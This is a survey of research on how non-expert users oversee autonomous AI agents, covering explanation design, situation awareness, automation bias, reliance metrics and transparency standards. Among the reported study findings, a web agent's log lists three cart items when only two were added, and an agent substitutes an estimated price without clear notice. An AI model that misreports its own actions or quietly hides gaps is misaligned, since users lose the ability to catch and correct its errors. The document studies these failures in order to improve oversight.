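# Explanation and dialogue for non-expert users of autonomous agents

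## What a non-expert must do to supervise an agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by clicking through websites, editing files or steering a car, without being told what to do at each one. Many people who now use agents are non-experts, meaning that they have no training in how such systems work inside, though they may know the task very well. Researchers on explanation and dialogue study what an agent should show these users, and what users should be able to ask it, so that they can catch and correct its mistakes. The field draws on human-computer interaction, explainable AI, and older research on pilots and plant operators who supervise automatic machinery.

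In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and would visit four times a year. All the participants were familiar with AI agents, but none had used this one, a research system called Magentic-UI that operates a web browser while the user watches, steps in or does something else. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though the researchers counted a default choice as correct unless the participant had specified something else. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six noticed, but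 none of those three got to the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two people spotted this, one because the system raised it and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment.

A savings figure looks the same whether the youth price came from the aquarium's own page or from a guess, so the parent needs more than the final answer. An explanation is information about why the agent did, will do or did not do something, such as a note that it found no youth price and estimated one. In an explanation dialogue, the user can question, challenge and narrow down that account by asking where the estimate came from and then what the total would be at some other price. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and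 Nazir, 2022) uses "transparency" for an interface that conveys what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Magentic-UI provided plenty of this information in an execution trace, a step-by-step record of plans, actions and screenshots, but most participants found the trace long and repetitive. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, reports one participant's remark that the code in the trace could overwhelm people without a computer science background.

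### Notice, understand, decide, correct

Oversight of an agent breaks down into four steps, and each calls for different information.

| Step | The user's question | Information needed | In the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Is something off? | A sign that stands out from routine output while the user is looking | A mark on the youth price showing that it is an estimate |
| Understand | What went wrong, and what does it affect? | The cause, and the link from the faulty step to the result | The agent found no price, and the savings figure rests on its guess |
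| Decide | Is it worth stepping in? | The stakes, the cost of checking, and whether the action is reversible | Whether a few dollars would change the choice of ticket |
| Correct | How do I put it right? | What the user can change, and whether the change took effect | A place to enter the real price, and a new total |

The aquarium participants had trouble at several of these points. Half of those who got an estimated youth price never noticed it. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and understood the problem, saying that this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to let it pass and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The two who found the residency assumption decided to act and asked for resident prices, but the system did not fulfil both requests.

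A feature can therefore help with one step but not the next. Magentic-UI presents users with a decision by asking for approval before it takes an action they cannot reverse. Four of the twelve participants wanted to respond by suggesting an alternative, but the prompt only let them answer yes or no.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured at which steps people fail when supervising an agent. Their 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In two of each person's six tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, an error that passed the checks supplied with the task. One function kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund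 would, because the balance should be zero.

Of the 71 attempts with a usable result, 65 included some checking beyond the compulsory test, but only 35 produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 attempts and repaired it in 26, and two more repairs came about by other routes. Most failures therefore occurred because users never obtained such evidence, while five occurred because they misread it and four because the repair failed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an interface that only makes correction easier will help few of the people who need it.

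These participants could all read at least a little Python, so they don't represent the general public well. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The trend is rough, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it suggests that knowing the task matters more than knowing the tool. If so, a parent who knows about tickets is somewhat better placed to supervise an agent than someone who delegates a task because it is beyond them.

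A user can start the four steps before the agent has finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. A parent could in principle do the same, starting by telling the agent "we live in Seattle", but that requires knowing beforehand that the aquarium has a resident price.

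### Situation awareness and the irony of automation

Human-factors researchers discuss the first two steps, and part of the third, as situation awareness. In the usual account, from *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995), a person perceives what is going on, comprehends it and anticipates what comes next, but limited attention and working memory make this harder. In the aquarium task, a user with situation awareness perceives that the youth price is an estimate, comprehends that the savings figure depends on it, and anticipates that the agent, if told to go ahead, will buy passes based on a guess.

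People who do a job themselves pick up this awareness while doing it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information. A parent who comes back from cooking dinner to find a finished answer on the screen has the same problem.

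Bainbridge's paper gave the field its central idea, the irony that a more capable automated system leaves its supervisor less able to step in on the rare occasion when it fails. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring and rescue, and people are badly placed to do either. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Manual skill and working knowledge fade without use. If a computer has the job because human judgement is inadequate, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for knowing which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, but non-expert users of consumer agents usually get none.

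Not all of this applies to the parent, who won't forget how to look up a ticket price after handing the task over a few times. The parent's problem is more that a thorough check means doing the comparison again, so the agent saves no time. Bainbridge mentions a similar case, a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

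There is more evidence that people who merely watch lose awareness. A 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, as summarised in slides from the National Academies, found that situation awareness falls as the degree of automation rises, even while the automation is working well. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a lack of mental engagement. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which measured and self-rated awareness barely correlated. Similarly, in the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect and gave a rating. Asking users whether they feel aware of what the agent is doing is therefore a weak test of any design.

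Bainbridge recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. This applies directly to the aquarium, since an agent that fills a gap with a plausible number hides its failure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified the faulty code in tasks where the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

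### Automation bias and trust

Lost awareness explains errors that people do not see. Automation bias can also explain why people accept errors in plain view. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. This may be what happened in the five coding attempts in which participants generated output that exposed the defect and then passed over it, although simple misreading would leave the same record. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add anchoring, which means that people agree more readily with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. A user who delegates a task nearly always sees the agent's answer first.

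Reducing trust is not always the remedy, because people can trust or rely on an agent too little as well as too much. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, which can also depend on time pressure and effort. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

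Lee and See ask for calibration, a level of trust that matches what the system can do. They refine this with resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and functional specificity, which is how far it distinguishes between a system's functions. A well-calibrated parent would trust the agent's multiplication and doubt its youth price. In a later experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often did nearly the opposite, checking the arithmetic, which is easy to verify, and missing errors elsewhere.

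Trust may also depend more on the most recent result than on the long-run record. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the evidence is weak.

### Hit rate and correct-rejection rate

Whether reliance is appropriate shows in what people accept and what they reject, sorted by whether the agent was right.

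| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Hit | Overreliance |
| **User rejects** | Needless rejection | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct outputs that the user accepts, so it uses only the left-hand column. The correct-rejection rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the user rejects, and uses only the right-hand one. Appropriate reliance means that both are high. Overall accuracy mixes them in proportion to how often the agent is right:

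accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × correct-rejection rate,

where p is the share of outputs that are correct.

A small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on incorrect answers need to be reported separately. Twelve people judged an agent's finished answers with the help of a flowchart of its steps. They judged about 92% of the correct answers rightly but only 39% of the incorrect ones, for an overall accuracy of 57%. (These two rates are approximate because, for some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a right verdict.) Two thirds of the answers were wrong by design. If the same people had checked an agent that was right nine times in ten, and had checked it no better, their overall accuracy would have been 86%. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 90%. Overall accuracy can therefore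 make a useless safeguard look effective, especially when the agent is usually right. Measures of sensitivity and bias are calculated from the same four cells (correct and incorrect answers, each judged rightly or wrongly).

### What makes an agent harder to oversee than a single prediction

The table is designed for one output and one verdict, which suits a risk score, the kind of output that oversight research dealt with for years. An agent's run contains many steps, any of which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the intermediate material arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it, and that early mistakes carry through the rest of the plan. A user may be right to accept most of a run and reject one step.

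Many of the steps also rest on choices that nobody stated. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that users compress what they want into a brief prompt, and cites studies of chart generation in which models made consequential design choices without the user noticing. The agent in the aquarium example made different assumptions about the same family's residency depending on the web page. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the visitor was a Washington resident. At the aquarium, where claiming residency means ticking a box, it consistently assumed that the visitor was not. A stronger model would probably find the youth price more often, but better browsing would not reveal where the user lives.

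An agent's mistakes can also have side effects. A person can ignore a bad prediction, but an agent may already have deleted a file, made private data public or spent money. The agent's record of its actions may also be wrong. In another of the Magentic-UI tasks, a participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

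Finally, the person supervising the agent is also its customer. Monitoring is a control-room operator's job, but Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent's user as having to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging accuracy and safety, and foreseeing consequences, which may lead to approval fatigue. Most participants in the aquarium study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, which is a sensible reason to use one. The user also decides what counts as an acceptable result. Asked to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, the agent returned five of the six to one participant, who saw that one was missing and judged the result "probably good enough". That was a reasonable decision for the user to make, but they could make it only because they knew about the missing recipe.

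## Working out what users need explained, and when

For users to learn about gaps like the missing tuna recipe, a designer has to work out beforehand which facts they will want and make sure the agent records them. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) suggests starting with the questions users ask, then using them to choose an explanation technique, design the interface and evaluate the result. *Questioning the AI* (2020) provides a bank of these questions and argues that an explanation can be suitable only for a particular question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) pairs question types with techniques. If a user asks "what if", for example, the system can show how its prediction would change with a different input.

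These methods mostly address predictions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) examines what people would ask a system that acts. Its 100 participants watched short videos of household robots at work and read reports of chores a robot had done while its owner was out. They came up with 1,893 usable questions. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done, followed by what it was able to do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). Why-questions, the main concern of research on explainable robots, made up 9.8%.

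Participants also rated the importance of each question they wrote. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, scored highest, at 4.01 out of 5, although they made up only 6.1% of the total. Why-questions scored second lowest, at 3.58. That gap is small, and few of the scenarios involved a failure, so the ratings are a poor reason to leave out answers to why-questions. People may care much more about causes once something has gone wrong. Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated emergency in *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* and found that most explanation-related messages between human teammates sought clarification of decisions or actions.

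What people ask also depends on what they have seen and what they know. Questions about details made up 36% of the questions asked after a written report, but only 16% of those asked after a video. A parent who comes back to a finished answer about aquarium tickets is more like someone who has read a report than someone who has watched a video. The 76 participants with little experience of robots asked more about plain facts than the other 24 did, and less about potential problems. If a system waits for questions, novices may therefore miss the information that participants rated most important.

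### From questions to requirements

Each type of question helps with a different part of oversight and requires the agent to keep different information.

| Question | Example from the aquarium task | Main step it supports | What the agent must have available |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | What price did you use for the children? | Notice | Its actions, and the source of each figure |
| Why? | Why did you estimate it? | Understand | The circumstances that led to the choice |
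| Why not? | Why didn't you use the resident price? | Understand | The alternatives, and what ruled them out |
| What if? | What would we save if we went only twice? | Decide | A way to rerun or simulate the task |
| How do I change it? | How do I tell you that we live in Seattle? | Correct | The settings and assumptions that the user can edit |

The boundaries are loose, since a good answer to "what?" may give the user enough information to make a decision, but the table still gives a designer something to test. A participant in Wachowiak and colleagues' study wanted to ask, "Did the dishes look rinsed when you put them in the dishwasher?" A robot can answer that truthfully only if it recorded the state of the dishes at the time.

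A list of users' questions has two gaps. First, it can leave out attempts to correct the agent. Wachowiak and colleagues excluded 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" That made sense for a study of explanation, but it left little information in the dataset about how people try to change what a robot does. Second, users can't ask about an assumption they don't know the agent has made, such as where the family lives. A designer therefore also needs to work backwards from the agent's known mistakes and ask what information would have exposed each one.

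### What triggers a need for explanation

Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, argue that explanations matter most at first use and after unexpected behaviour. At first use, people have no experience of the agent, so it should treat them as novices and tell them what it is for. For example, a robot that approaches a customer in a shopping centre should begin by explaining its purpose. After unexpected behaviour, users need to know whether the agent made a mistake or had a good reason that wasn't obvious. At other times, explanations should be available on request. The paper's argument is conceptual and is not tested in an experiment.

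Users seem more likely to want an explanation when an agent surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first although the cups are closer. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If the ratings entered the model as 1 to 5, the results imply that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would still want an explanation, rising to 89% at the midpoint of the scale. These estimates are rough because the 120 responses came from so few people.

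Participants preferred explanations that gave the circumstance behind the robot's choice, for instance that it can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. They rated these 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for long accounts of everything the robot believed and 1.59 for explanations that gave only the overall goal. These ratings show which explanations people like, but the study did not test whether any of them helped people catch a mistake.

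Users can't rely on surprise to tell them when to check an agent's work, because the most dangerous errors may not surprise them. For example, a youth price can be wrong but plausible enough that nobody questions it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that people ask for fewer explanations as they become familiar with someone and come to trust them. This saves effort when the trust is deserved, but it also means that users who rely too much on an agent will ask the fewest questions.

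Wang and colleagues' algorithm has a similar weakness. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a user expects to follow each other, explains any action that is not on the list, and then adds it. A browser agent that worked this way might explain the first price it estimates and then estimate others without telling the user.

Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, offer a broader set of triggers for explanation, also untested. A user may ask directly, out of mistrust, uncertainty, lack of knowledge or curiosity. The agent may also need to explain unprompted, because the matter is urgent or it is uncertain about its own decision. It might detect confusion from a frown or an "um", which is more realistic for a robot with a camera than for a web assistant. Finally, the agent's beliefs or plans may conflict with the user's. Even when the two understand each other perfectly, they may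 disagree about how to reach the goal, and the user then needs enough information to accept the agent's method or overrule it.

For the aquarium agent, uncertainty is the most useful of these triggers, because the software can flag an estimated price whether or not the parent is surprised. A conflict with the user's goal is harder to detect when the user never stated the relevant preference. The agent would then have to flag its assumption about that preference or ask the user.

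### Explanations help more when the rules are complex

In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2020), Raymond, Gunes and Prorok tested whether the value of an explanation depends on how complicated the system is. Their 35 participants steered a character across a grid shared with eight software agents. Players started with 50 units of fuel and lost one for every move, five for every collision and one for every ten seconds. When two paths crossed, a set of rules determined who had right of way. Each player had the rules on paper and played with two, four or nine of them, once with hints and once without.

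The program produced a hint by running a hidden argument between the player's side and the other agent. Each side cited a rule that defeated the other's last claim until one of them had no reply. The hint then gave the winning reason along with a losing one, making it a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" In the two-rule game, for example, a higher rank gives right of way, but a character on a task has priority over one that isn't, whatever their ranks. A hint could be that the other agent has priority because it is on a task, even though the player outranks it.

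Hints improved scores and reduced collisions significantly more in the nine-rule game than in either of the simpler ones. In the two-rule game, players scored higher without them. In interviews, six of the 11 people who played with two rules said the hints were not useful, while nine of the 12 who played with nine rules said they relied mainly on them. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, had already distinguished systems for which explanations are unhelpful, beneficial or critical. Raymond and colleagues suggest that complexity partly determines which category a system falls into.

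The groups were small, but the result makes sense because reading a hint takes time, and a player who can apply two rules at a glance gains little from it. The experiment is less informative about oversight, because the agents never made a mistake and the hints were always right. It shows that explanations can help people act on correct information, but not whether the nine players who relied on hints would have rejected a wrong one.

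### How the setting changes the requirements

Complexity is only one consideration. The table below compares typical cases in five domains. In the table, "remote vehicles" means drones, underwater vehicles and other machines that someone supervises from a distance.

| Domain | Time to act | Reversibility | What the user can check independently | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web assistants | Often minutes, but a purchase takes effect at once | Easy for drafts and carts, harder for payments and sent messages | Source pages, the cart, the finished file | Screen |
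| Cars | Often seconds or less | A route is easy to change, a collision is final | The road, but not what the sensors detected | Speech, sounds and brief visual signals |
| Household robots | Seconds near people, hours for chores done while they are out | The user can move a misplaced item but not unbreak a plate | The state of the room, but not always how it got that way | Speech nearby, screen for later reports |
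| Health devices | Seconds for an alarm, days for some treatment decisions | The user can repeat a missed reminder but may not be able to undo a wrong dose | Symptoms, and sometimes a second measurement | Screen or speech, depending on the user's sight and hearing |
| Remote vehicles | Seconds to hours, less any delay in the connection | A route is easy to change while the connection holds, a lost vehicle may be gone for good | Often little beyond what the vehicle transmits | Screen, with speech or sound for alerts |

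The time available limits how long an explanation can be. Papagni and colleagues cite a study of explanations for self-driving cars in which participants never had to take the wheel, so they had as long as they liked to interpret the explanations. An explanation that works for such a passenger may be useless to a driver who has to brake. If there is no time to explain during the event, the designer has to prepare the user beforehand and give the fuller explanation afterwards.

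An explanation's accuracy matters more when users cannot check it independently. A parent can open the aquarium's website, but the supervisor of an underwater vehicle may have no other source. Papagni and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible and still rest on false premises. If users cannot check such an explanation, it could do more harm than giving none, because it removes a doubt they should have kept. The experiments in cars, homes and healthcare discussed later give a better idea of how people cope with these conditions.

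### When several agents share the work

Some products divide a task among several agents, though the user may see only one assistant. For instance, one agent might find ticket prices, another calculate the savings and a third check the answer. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that such a system should show which agent performed each step and in what role. Knowing the role helps the user decide what to check, such as the sources if the agent gathered information, or whether a message says what they meant if the agent drafted it.

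They also call for explanations of coordination, meaning how the system divided the task, whether the agents worked independently, and how it resolved disagreements. Otherwise users may take agreement between agents as proof that the answer is right. Suppose two agents each get the youth price wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But if the second agent reuses the first one's estimate, both will be wrong one time in ten, the same as with a single agent. Telling the parent that both agents used the same estimate would help more than saying that they agreed.

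Jang and Sundar present no experiment, and their proposal could backfire. They note that people may trust an agent more because it is labelled a specialist, so naming a "price expert" and a "verification expert" could increase overreliance. Labels also lengthen an execution trace that users already struggle to read. A sensible compromise would be to show up front only disagreements and shared sources that affect the result, and to provide the full record of who did what on request.

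### What the IEEE standard and the EU AI Act require

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives its publication date as 4 March 2022. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets separate levels of transparency for end users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For end users of robots, the levels are:

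- Level 1: a user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
- Level 2: an interactive visualisation or simulation of the manual's contents.
- Level 3: a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- Level 4: a function that answers "what would you do if…?"

The draft standard does not define level 5 for end users, although IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that the published standard has five levels for each group. The end-user levels are not cumulative, so a designer can provide one without the levels below it. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues decide that a hospital vacuum cleaner needs only levels 1 and 2 because it has few behaviours. This fits what Raymond and colleagues found with simple rules.

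Level 4 corresponds to the questions that Wachowiak's participants rated most important, but no level requires an answer to "how do I change it?" A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group, so in principle it could comply by serving accident investigators without offering users anything.

The draft defines transparency as honest, relevant information in a form meaningful to the recipient, but it doesn't specify how to produce that information. Assessors check whether a feature is present, and the end-user levels set no threshold for how well people must understand it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can lead to overconfidence. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the standard covers how subsystems interact within one autonomous system, but not the transparency of one system to another. It may therefore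 not cover a web assistant that hands part of a task to another company's agent.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. These requirements cover all four steps of oversight, including correction.

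An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, has delayed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation.

Article 14 does not specify how many errors a person must be able to catch, how quickly, or with what kind of explanation. A person can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Under the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not considered a deployer. An agent that compares aquarium tickets would not normally count as high-risk anyway, so Article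 14 gives the parent at home no right to an explanation of the youth price.

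## Producing an explanation that matches what the agent did

A company that decides to explain the youth price anyway needs a source for the explanation. The explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, rather than just sounding right. How easily a designer can achieve this depends on how the agent makes decisions. Some agents choose actions from goals and beliefs stored in readable form, so software can look up the reasons. Others compute a plan from a description of the world, and software can work out which parts of that description matter to the user. Agents built on language models, including most of today's web assistants, provide neither source, but they leave a record of their steps and a possibly inaccurate account of their reasons.

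### Looking up the goal and belief behind an action

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way of explaining such an agent's actions. The agent keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and when a user asks about an action, an algorithm selects which beliefs and goals to mention. Often either a belief or a goal would explain the action. For example, we could say that a boy opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is.

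Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, sets out the selection in detail, using an agent that fetches coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. These options form a goal-plan tree, with the overall goal at the top, the ways of reaching it below, and single actions at the bottom. Suppose the agent picks up its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen, and the user asks why it picked up the card. The algorithm then works as follows:

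1. It climbs the tree from the action to the goal that the action served, which was to get coffee from the kitchen. It leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, which is less informative.
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible: a staff card was available, and the agent had one of its own. It drops any condition that the agent's earlier steps brought about.
3. It adds the beliefs that ruled out other options. Ann was not in her office.
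4. It adds the agent's preferences among the options that remained, which Winikoff calls valuings. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and the kitchen to the shop.

These six facts are faithful because the agent used the same tree to choose the action. Wang and colleagues do something similar for their kitchen robot. They gather the conditions attached to all its current intentions and add the next actions meant to change those conditions. This produces the robot's explanation about having its hands full.

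The method has two limits. Someone has to write the tree, which is feasible for a robot with a few chores but not for an assistant that might do anything on the web. The agent's beliefs may also be false. If Ann was in her office, "Ann was out" is still a faithful account of the agent's choice, and a user who has just spoken to Ann can use it to see where the agent went wrong.

### Correcting the user's picture of a plan

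A planning agent works out its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from options somebody wrote in advance. Given a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its conditions, effects and cost, it searches for the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that such a plan puzzles people when their understanding of the situation differs from the planner's. In that case, they call justifying the plan on the planner's own terms a "soliloquy". They propose model reconciliation instead, which finds the smallest correction to the user's understanding that makes the plan look like the best one.

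To put this formally, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model, R, but in the user's model, H, something better seems to be available:

C(π, R) = C\*(R), but C(π, H) > C\*(H).

A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all taken from R, that turns H into a new model H′ in which the plan is the cheapest:

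C(π, H′) = C\*(H′).

The shortest complete explanation uses the fewest corrections.

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from the post room to an office. The user expects it to use the direct corridor, which takes three minutes, but it goes round by the loading bay, which takes eight. The robot has four facts that the user lacks.

| What the robot has on its map and the user doesn't know | In the explanation? | Why |
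|---|---|---|
| The direct corridor is closed | Yes | Without it, the user still expects a three-minute trip |
| A new door opens a five-minute route through the courtyard | No | It would make the loading bay look like a worse choice |
| A step in the courtyard is too high for the robot | No | The user doesn't know about the courtyard route, so there is no need to rule it out |
| A storeroom upstairs is locked | No | No route to the office goes past it |

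The program tries single corrections to the user's map, then pairs, and so on, checking after each attempt which route the user would choose. Here one correction is enough. Once the user knows that the corridor is closed, the fastest route on their map is the eight-minute one the robot took, so the robot only needs to say, "The direct corridor is closed." A cruder method that corrects only the user's mistakes about the steps in the plan would produce no explanation, because the user was right about the loading bay.

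A short explanation can stop making sense when the user learns more. If the user hears about the new courtyard door, choosing the loading bay seems foolish again, because a five-minute route seems to be open. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the user learns from the robot's map. In this example, it would also mention the step. Such explanations take longer to find. In one set of test problems, the search took more than half an hour, compared with less than two minutes for the shortest explanation. Even the shortest can take a long time to find when the two models differ in many ways. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten.

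A more serious difficulty for consumer products is that the method needs the user's model. The 2017 paper takes that model as given and assumes that people can plan as well as the computer. A real robot has to guess the model, and if it wrongly assumes that the user has heard about the corridor, it will conclude that its route needs no explanation.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids some of this guesswork by starting from the user's question. It treats "why not go through the courtyard?" as an extra constraint on the planning problem, and the planner then looks for a plan that goes that way. In the example, the planner would find none because of the step, and the robot could say so without knowing what else the user believes.

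People seem to understand these corrections. In a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) showed 27 people a robot's routes through a damaged building. Participants had an outdated map and could give up a few points to see corrections to it. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best available or merely workable, and lost 20 for a wrong answer. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best.

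Participants were told that some routes might be impossible, but none were, and the corrections were always true. The study therefore shows that people can follow a good explanation of a workable plan. It did not test whether they would notice that a robot was about to fail.

The same study also examined having the robot do what the user expects instead of explaining itself. Routes that looked best on the participant's map had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Even when the robot followed the expected route, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

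### Contrast and selection as ways to shorten an explanation

Both methods leave out most of what the agent has on record, and research on how people explain things to each other helps to justify this. Winikoff reports in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that Miller's 2019 review of that research found human explanations to be contrastive, selective and social. People explain why one thing happened instead of another, mention only some of the causes, and take into account what they think the listener already knows.

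A contrastive explanation keeps only the facts that separate the action from the alternative the user has in mind. If the user asks the coffee agent why it picked up its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the algorithm drops the goal and everything that led the agent to choose the kitchen. Those facts don't separate the two options, since either card would have got the agent into the kitchen. Two of the six facts remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one. Winikoff tested this approach on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations exceeded about ten facts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

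This saving depends on knowing which alternative the user has in mind. If the user asks only "why did you pick up your card?", Winikoff's algorithm keeps every fact that would matter for any plausible alternative. For the coffee agent, the alternatives include going to Ann's office and going to the shop, so the explanation again includes all six facts.

Selection is harder to turn into a rule. Model reconciliation selects the explanation with the fewest corrections, but several may tie. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory. How much people leave out when explaining also seems to depend on their instructions. In another part of the 2018 study, two separate groups took the robot's place and marked corrections on a teammate's map. The 12 people in one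 group mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked the 10 people in the other group to use as little information as possible, and most gave the shortest sufficient set.

Some participants noticed that an explanation given after the event can also leave out whatever the event has made obvious. For example, if the robot has just driven through a passage that the user thought was blocked, the user can work out that it was clear.

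People do not always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. When all the participants later compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that participants weren't thinking of tossing, and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

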